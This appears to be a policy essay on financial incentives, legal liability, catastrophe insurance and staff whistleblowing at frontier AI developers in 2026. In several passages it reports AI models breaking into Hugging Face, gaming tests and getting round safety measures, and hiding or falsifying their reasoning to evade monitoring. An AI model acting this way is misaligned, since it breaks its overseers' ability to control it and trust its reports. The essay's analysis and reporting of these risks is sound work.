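In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its models' July break-in at Hugging Face. The state alleged that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable, the Los Angeles Times reported.

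Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, following Florida in June. According to Tech Policy Press, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says its protections for different ages lead the industry. If the states are right, users lost their health or their lives because of these failures, while the company stands to lose money and reputation.

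Some contract workers have suffered too. TIME reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of violence and sexual abuse, and that some described lasting distress. OpenAI used the labels to build a filter that made its product safer for other people, but the workers had no say in the product's release.

OpenAI can afford to pay large damages, but Character.AI could not. Its service let people chat with invented characters, and several families sued it after their teenage children harmed or killed themselves. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Dupré, 2026) describes the case of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died in 2024 after forming a romantic attachment to one of the characters. The company settled several lawsuits early in 2026 and filed for bankruptcy on 12 October.

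Character.AI's bankruptcy probably had more to do with its computing costs than with the lawsuits against it. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* quotes the chief executive blaming "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds". But Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing 404 Media's account of a court filing, reports that the company spent $10 million a month on computing in 2025. Its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so it could hardly have survived long even without the lawsuits.

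Little money is left for anyone with a claim against Character.AI. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), one buyer bid just over $32 million for the platform, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the company's intellectual property and certain legal claims. The bids total about $52 million, before the cost of keeping the service running. The company, which investors valued at $1 billion in 2023, was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month in August.

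The buyer may also avoid liability for old claims. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) proposes to sell the assets free of all claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows. Rijo (2026) explains in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the contract the platform's buyer signed in November, when its offer was only $10 million, required the court to find the buyer not liable for users' earlier chats. The court scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December. If the court approves such a term, the sale will be an example of the judgment-proof problem, because a family with an unsettled claim will have to share what remains in the bankruptcy with the other creditors while the service carries on under its new owner.

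Character.AI's founders did much better. In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and rehire Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had left Google to start it. The Wall Street Journal reported that Shazeer made hundreds of millions of dollars from the deal. In October 2024 Setzer's mother sued the company, both founders and Google. The parties settled without publishing the terms, so outsiders can't tell whether either founder paid anything.

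Users' privacy was also at stake. According to Dupré, 42 attorneys general tried to block the sale, and they say the company's data covers more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million that belong to minors. Adults' chats will go to the buyer, but Character.AI says that minors' accounts will not.

OpenAI could survive claims that would have ruined Character.AI many times over, but not the claims from a pandemic. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million. At that rate, a million deaths would be a $13 trillion loss, or 26 times what investors thought OpenAI was worth in October 2025.

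### Shares, options and control

People at these companies can become very rich without waiting for a stock-market listing. Reuters reported that current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, at a $500 billion valuation. According to The Wall Street Journal, stock-based pay at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. Forbes estimated in 2025 that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders was worth $3.7 billion, about 2% of the company. The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which reduces what they can spend on themselves but still gives them power over where billions of dollars go.

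People who own shares in a developer can lose money from a release as well as gain it. In an invented example, a release would add $200 billion to a company's value if it went well and wipe out the company's existing value of $500 billion if it caused a disaster. Someone with 2% of the shares would gain $4 billion or lose $10 billion. Counting only the money, the release would be worth the risk to them if the chance of disaster was below 4/(4 + 10), or 29%. If society stood to gain $1 trillion or lose $13 trillion, its threshold would be 7%.

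Selling half the shares beforehand would not change the 29%, because it would halve both the gain and the loss. It would leave the seller with a fortune whatever happened next, as Google's deal did for Character.AI's founders. Stock options are more of a problem, because they let the holder buy shares later at a fixed price. The holder profits if the share price rises above that price and need not buy if it falls. Someone whose options are worth little today therefore has a large share of the gain from a successful release and almost no share of the loss.

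Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI, and he received none when the company restructured in October 2025. He has had other financial interests in its success, such as a large stake in Reddit when it agreed in 2024 to supply OpenAI with data. But influence and a place in history are probably larger rewards for him, and a board cannot adjust those by changing his contract. Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta and controls about 60% of the votes, so he could lose an enormous sum in a survivable disaster, and no other shareholder could overrule him.

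Anthropic's planned listing should make some of these stakes easier to see. American rules require a company's prospectus to state how many shares each director and top executive owns and to describe how the company protects them from legal costs. After a listing, those people must report most trades in the company's shares within two business days, so outsiders would find out if an executive sold heavily just before a risky release.

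Safety staff usually receive shares too, so the people who test a model also profit from its release. They have less to gain than a founder, but $1.5 million may matter more to someone with a mortgage than another billion does to a billionaire. Contract workers generally get wages but no shares.

### How much of a lawsuit reaches an individual

Limited liability protects people as shareholders, but they remain responsible for their own wrongful acts, so engineers as well as chief executives can face claims. When the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025, they also sued its chief executive, Sam Altman, and included placeholders for ten unnamed employees and ten unnamed investors.

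In practice, several protections shield people's savings from such a claim. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware law allows a company's charter to excuse directors from paying damages to the company or its shareholders for mere carelessness. Since 2022 it has also allowed a narrower exemption for senior officers. Neither exemption covers bad faith or disloyalty.

The company can also *indemnify* its people, which means paying their legal bills, settlements and damages if they acted in good faith. When shareholders sue on the company's behalf, as they did at TEPCO, the company can generally pay its directors' legal costs but not their damages. Directors' and officers' insurance is meant to cover those damages, and it can still pay if the company goes bankrupt. These policies usually exclude deliberate fraud, and many also exclude claims for bodily injury, which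 a company may insure separately.

After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people, shareholders sued the company's directors for failing to oversee safety. The case settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which insurers paid in full.

OpenAI and Anthropic are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against the interests of people the company affects. Shareholders can sue to enforce this duty if they together own at least 2% of the shares, but the other people affected cannot. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough, so Anthropic's directors may face more such lawsuits after a listing.

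Insurance cannot spare anyone a prison sentence, so charges of fraud or of lying to a regulator are the most serious legal threat to an individual. But prosecutors may charge only the people who signed the papers and not the executives above them, as happened at Davis-Besse.

### Compulsory insurance against catastrophe

If a developer cannot pay for a catastrophe, the law could make it insure against one. Suppose a safeguard costing $250 million a year would cut the annual chance of a $500 billion disaster from 0.4% to 0.2%, which would save society an average of $1 billion a year. A developer with $50 billion to lose would save only $100 million a year on average, so a self-interested one would not buy the safeguard. If the developer also had to carry $100 billion of insurance, and the insurer could see that the safeguard worked, the developer's premium should fall by about $200 million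 a year. Its total saving would then be about $300 million a year, more than the safeguard costs.

Insurance premiums are also due every year, so executives have to budget for them long before any disaster. That could influence a chief executive who does not fear being sued.

Trout weighs two opposing effects of the proposal. Insurance makes a company less careful because someone else will pay. But the insurer can also make the company more careful by charging careless customers more, inspecting them, leaving them to pay part of any loss, or refusing to cover them. It can also fund safety research. The policy makes the public safer only if this second effect is larger, and sometimes it has not been. Insurers have charged too little in order to win customers, and have encouraged box-ticking that protects a company from lawsuits without preventing accidents.

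Trout would require insurance only for catastrophes because customers and competitors already punish a company for many ordinary faults in its products. If the developers jointly owned the insurer, each would have a financial reason to watch the others, as American reactor owners do. A developer could not satisfy the law by setting up its own insurer, because the developer would still bear the loss.

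The main difficulty is pricing the insurance. Trout points to insurers' experience with nuclear accidents, terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks, but in each of those fields insurers had some past events to study or a technology that changed fairly slowly. An insurer with only a few customers might also find it hard to refuse one of them.

Insurance would not directly reduce the risk of extinction, because an insurer would never have to pay that claim and so has no financial reason to charge for the risk. Insurance would help only where a precaution against a survivable disaster, such as better monitoring, also made extinction less likely.

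### Why someone who would die too might still go ahead

A person who would die in a catastrophe is already as physically exposed to it as anyone can be. In his paper on superintelligence, Bostrom gives a reason why even that person might accept a high risk. He compares building such AI to dangerous heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of the disease, while critics often compare it to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and ageing will eventually kill almost everyone now alive without a radical change in medicine, which superintelligence might bring.

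This is a serious argument, but the very high risks it seems to justify depend on particular assumptions. The 97% break-even point counts only people alive today, assumes that success would bring them very long lives, and gives a year of life in the distant future the same weight as next year. Bostrom relaxes the last assumption in later models. With a 3% annual discount rate, which he treats as a medium value, an ordinary remaining life is worth about 18 years today and a life after a successful launch about 33. The break-even risk in a choice between launching now and never launching then falls from 97% to about 44%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, it would rise to 72%.

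A decision-maker can also delay the launch. Bostrom's model assumes that about 2.5% of people would die during each year of delay. If launching today carried a 20% risk of killing everyone, a year of safety work would be worth the wait if it brought the risk below about 18%.

170,000 deaths a day come to only about 0.8% of the world's population a year. The model spreads deaths evenly over time, but most of them are decades away. With the real death rate, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered a 20% risk to 19.4%. Short delays therefore look considerably better than in the model, though the difference shrinks for longer delays as people age.

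Even with his own figures, Bostrom often favours a pause before full deployment. He expects safety work to go fastest once developers have the finished system to study, so he would build it quickly and then wait for months or a few years. He notes that company leaders or policymakers may decide how long the pause lasts, and that safety tests are valuable only if these people are willing to act on the results. A company leader with a large financial stake in launching may be unwilling to do so.

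The argument also faces moral objections. A heart patient consents to surgery, but AI developers would be deciding for eight billion people and making money by going ahead. The simple calculation would also approve a plan certain to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, because the average would be 42 years per person, slightly more than the 40 they can expect now. Bostrom later allows for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives, but his typical value for this lowers the simple model's break-even risk only to about 93%. In an online discussion of the paper, one critic complained that it assumes away almost every moral and practical problem. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse its standpoint as a complete view, but that it might be part of a more plausible one.

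In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom calls the support for faster development in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Other things being equal, Bostrom's reasoning gives older people more reason than younger people to want an early launch, but Haggstrom, who is 58 and worries about living to 65, would rather wait.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that it is rational for selfish actors who value their own survival to accept greater risks than would be rational for humanity as a whole.

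But Bostrom's argument does not explain why the heads of AI companies in particular would be in a hurry. It implies that healthy, comfortable people should want a later launch than the old, the sick and the poor, and most of these executives are healthy and very rich. If they want to launch sooner than a typical nursing-home resident would, the more likely reasons are what they personally stand to gain, fear that a rival will launch first, or a belief that the danger is small.

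## What AI company staff and board members have said and done about the risk

Several people who run frontier AI developers have publicly put the odds of disaster far higher than any airline would accept for a flight, so a belief that the danger is tiny would not explain a decision by them to launch early.

### What leaders think the odds are

On 9 September 2026, Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can reverse a release, and gave the most precise estimate of the risk. He put the chance of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These figures imply that, if the first year passes safely, the risk rises to about 6% in each of the following two.

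His main reason is that AI may soon do all AI research without people. He thinks this could take from several months to several years. Each improvement would then produce more and better automated researchers, which might make more progress in six months than people have made in nearly a decade. Developers also train models by rewarding results, which could lead a model to undermine human control and hide what it has done. He describes the percentages as subjective beliefs.

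Dario Amodei gave a figure for the risk at an Axios event in September 2025, and Elon Musk gave one on Joe Rogan's podcast in February 2025. Demis Hassabis declined to give a number when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked for one in July 2025. The New York Times published an estimate by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, in 2024.

| Person | Position at the time | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
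| Paul Christiano | Director, OpenAI Foundation | 4% in one year, 15% in three | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive, Anthropic | 25% | Things going "really, really badly" |
| Elon Musk | Head of xAI | 20% | Annihilation |
| Demis Hassabis | Head of Google DeepMind | "Non-zero" | Catastrophe from AI |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Former researcher, OpenAI | 70% | AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity |

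These people shouldn't be ranked by their figures, because a risk with no end date should be higher than a risk over three years, and people might survive some of the outcomes Amodei has in mind. Still, Kokotajlo's figure is less than three times Amodei's, a much smaller gap than at NASA, where engineers put the risk of losing a shuttle a thousand times as high as managers did.

A chief executive can believe the risk is 25% and still approve a release, because the 25% covers what every developer might do, while the decision depends on how much that one release adds. A leader who expects rivals to go ahead anyway may think it adds almost nothing, or even that having a careful company in the lead makes everyone safer. Likewise, in Tan's model of a race, a disaster that both competitors would share does not affect their choices. The belief that one's own release adds little or no risk is also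 convenient, and the head of every company in the race can hold it at once.

### The *Pacing the Frontier* letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of several developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The tools were for use if a slowdown ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The employees did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

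The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories that day:

| Employer | Signatories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

Nearly a quarter of the 1,134 signed anonymously. The total later reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026).

Company leaders signed alongside staff, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. On 4 June, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), so its employees who signed were agreeing with their employer.

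Asking for this also required little sacrifice. No developer falls behind if all of them slow down together, and an employee could sign without giving up any pay. The list is therefore good evidence of what these people fear, but not of what they would give up. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

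It is hard to find a decision that the letter changed. OpenAI slowed some of its training in August, but more likely because of the break-in and the early signs of danger from Astra. In September Amodei published an essay calling for an industry-wide slowdown, and some other executives backed him, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026). President Trump, whose government the signatories had asked for help, called such appeals a "hoax" that would weaken the United States against China. By late November Sam Altman was promoting limits that Pachocki had proposed for the whole industry. OpenAI and Anthropic kept building stronger models throughout this period.

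### A resignation at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had also signed the letter. On 8 September he announced that he had quit after four months, giving up his equity (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). He wrote on X that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone by the end of the decade.

Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, publicly agreed with him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger also said the company had no plan yet. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction could come within the next few years.

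Coxon gave up his equity, which makes it hard to accuse him of talking up his employer's shares. After four months he had probably earned few of them outright, so he mostly gave up future wealth. His sacrifice is evidence that he was sincere, but it does not show that he was right. Hubinger's agreement is stronger evidence of that, because Hubinger has spent years studying how models could deceive their developers.

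People who agree about the danger can still disagree about whether they will do more good inside a company or outside it. Christiano and Coxon both thought the danger was grave, but Christiano joined OpenAI's board in the same week that Coxon left the industry. Christiano wrote that AI developers, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He hoped to help change that, and said joining was not an endorsement.

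Leaving can also have unintended effects. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought OpenAI's leaders put commercial growth ahead of safety. Founding it gave them control over how one company behaves, but it also created a strong competitor to OpenAI.

Coxon's warning reached lawmakers, while Roger Boisjoly's objection to the *Challenger* launch reached them only after the accident. Dozens of members of Congress called for action. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that Senator Ted Cruz was working on a bill with colleagues from both parties. But House Republican leaders showed little urgency, and one senior Democrat told Solender that extreme predictions usually undermine the credibility of whoever makes them.

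Leaders who warn about the risk also face suspicion about their motives. *'Panic-inducing'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Moreno accused Amodei of taking an "alarmist approach" before Anthropic's stock-market listing.

### What anonymous staff told Axios

Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published on 24 November. The sources said that many employees at the two companies no longer believed anyone could safely release the strongest internal models. Some employees thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models or to keep the strongest ones for internal use.

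The sources gave two technical reasons. First, reinforcement learning rewards a model for passing tests, so a more capable model gets better at cheating on them, including by getting round safety measures. Second, researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch it misbehaving, but the most advanced models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version.

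Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security, and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denied that its employees had these doubts.

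More than two dozen sources, supported by the public statements of Hubinger and Marks, are enough to show that the doubts are real and that more than one or two people hold them. But the reporting can't establish how common the doubts are, because two dozen people are well under 1% of the two companies' staff, some of the sources worked elsewhere, and unhappy employees are the most likely to talk to a reporter. It is even weaker evidence of what executives think, since a researcher who sees a release go ahead may not know what the executive weighed before approving it.

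Six days later Anthropic announced that it was pausing the general release of new advanced models. The staff's doubts may have persuaded Amodei, or he may already have shared them, as he had been calling for a slowdown since September. The pause counts against the fear that executives would always choose profit, at least at Anthropic.

The Thiokol engineers objected to a single launch because of one part, and their managers had to accept or reject the objection before morning. Most of the AI staff's public objections are to the pace of the whole industry, so a chief executive can agree with them and still approve the next model. Unlike the engineers, the AI staff would be among those harmed in the worst outcome.

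### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases and, according to the three, coined the term "pacing", which the July letter popularized.

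OpenAI said that the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but did not disclose what they were.

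The researchers' accounts are more detailed:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He said that he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything, and that directors and senior executives knew about the work.
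- Wang said that OpenAI's reason was her access to an executive's email. OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, and she said she had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it to the executive within minutes.

Korbak and colleagues also denied leaking to The Information, which had published an article on 1 September about techniques that might make Astra harder to monitor. They argued that the article had damaged their own work.

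Both sides could be partly right. The researchers admit that OpenAI was writing its rules for the investigation as it went along, so they may have broken a policy while believing they were following it. A company that holds dangerous models also has good reason to be strict about secrets, and it might withhold details for legal reasons or to protect the people it dismissed. But OpenAI also had a possible motive for firing them, since a commitment to keep its models' reasoning readable could stop it from using a technique that made the models better. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the policies and the findings of OpenAI's investigation.

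OpenAI had already fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in 2024 for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said that the alleged leak was a planning document he had shared with outside researchers for comments, and that a memo he sent to the board about weak security had contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI denied that raising concerns had led to his firing.

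The three researchers dismissed in 2026 feared that OpenAI would use their case as an excuse to stop working with METR. Instead, OpenAI admitted METR and three other organisations as embedded assessors in November. Altman had promised outside evaluators this kind of access on 12 September, before the dismissals, so OpenAI may have been keeping that promise. The letter may also have made the promise more embarrassing to break.

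Even if OpenAI's reasons were good, its secrecy about them could discourage other employees from speaking. An engineer who doesn't know which conversation got Korbak fired can't tell which ones are safe, and may avoid talking to outside evaluators at all.

### The board that dismissed Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned, and Altman was back within five days. Three directors who focused on AGI safety lost their seats, according to Fortune (2024).

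Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI shows that staff may side with a chief executive against the board that is supposed to restrain him. Many employees had a financial reason to do so, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. They may also have been angry that the board explained so little. The dismissal was not a clear contest between safety and profit, because the directors never said that a dangerous model was the reason for it.

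Directors can be poorly informed as well. Helen Toner, who left the board after the dispute, said in 2024 that its members had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. OpenAI's current committee relies on employees for information and may also need their support if it ever reverses a release.

### What whistleblower law protects

In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI's exit agreements let the company threaten departing staff with the loss of shares they had already earned if they refused to promise never to criticise it. Kokotajlo had refused, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI dropped the condition and said it had never taken anyone's shares.

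In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies not to enforce agreements to stay silent about risks, to set up a way to contact directors and regulators anonymously, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives AI workers some of this. Booth (2025), in *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers*, presents its protections as a response to concerns that staff at such companies had raised. Under the text that Counsel Stack publishes, a frontier AI developer may not silence or punish a "covered employee" who reports a danger to any of these:

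- the state attorney general
- a federal authority
- a manager with authority over the employee
- another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem

The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the state's AI safety law, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107* (2026) defines such a risk to include a foreseeable danger of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people.

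According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It is unclear how far this definition extends. Critical safety incidents include a loss of control that injures someone, and a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, to escape monitoring. Other employees are protected only when they report violations of the law, and the statute does not protect people whose contracts are not under California law. That would generally leave out staff at Google DeepMind's headquarters in London.

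Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains that the company must update the employee every month and share the reports with its officers and directors at least every quarter, except any the employee has accused. Such a rule would have made it harder for Stockton Rush to control what OceanGate's board heard. But a quarterly report may reach directors after a model is public.

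If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. If the employee wins, the court can order the company to pay their legal fees.

SB 53's list of people to whom an employee can safely report does not include journalists, the public or outside evaluators. The law would therefore be unlikely to protect Korbak's conversations with METR or Balesni's with other companies, even if those conversations were the real reason for their dismissals. The danger must also be "specific", which is a problem for someone who worries, as Coxon does, that the whole industry is moving too fast. CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026) described proposals for a federal law as stalled in January 2026.

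### Whom the employees speak for

*Pacing the Frontier* shows that concern is widespread among people who build frontier AI models, but because its signatories chose to sign, it does not measure what share of those people are concerned. Those who did not sign may have disagreed, been busy or been afraid. Google's 191 signatories come from a workforce of well over 150,000, though most of its employees have nothing to do with frontier AI. Anthropic supplied almost half of the names, which is unsurprising because it recruits people who worry about AI and its chief executive had signed.

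Employees who hold equity have a reason to play down the danger, so their warnings deserve some extra weight. This applies less when they call for every company to slow down together, because the leading developers would stay ahead. As in other dangerous jobs, those who choose to stay may also be less worried than equally well-informed outsiders.

The employees do not represent the public either. Most of them chose this work and expect it to do a great deal of good, and the July statement opens with the hope of a "dramatically better future". Someone who expects less benefit from AI might reasonably want to stop it at a lower risk. One signatory at Anthropic, Christian Ryan, wrote that as a foreign national he saw an effort backed by the United States as "existential". He can at least sign a letter as an employee of a developer, which most people outside the United States cannot do. The signatories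 asked for tools to slow AI down, but they did not say who should decide when to use them.
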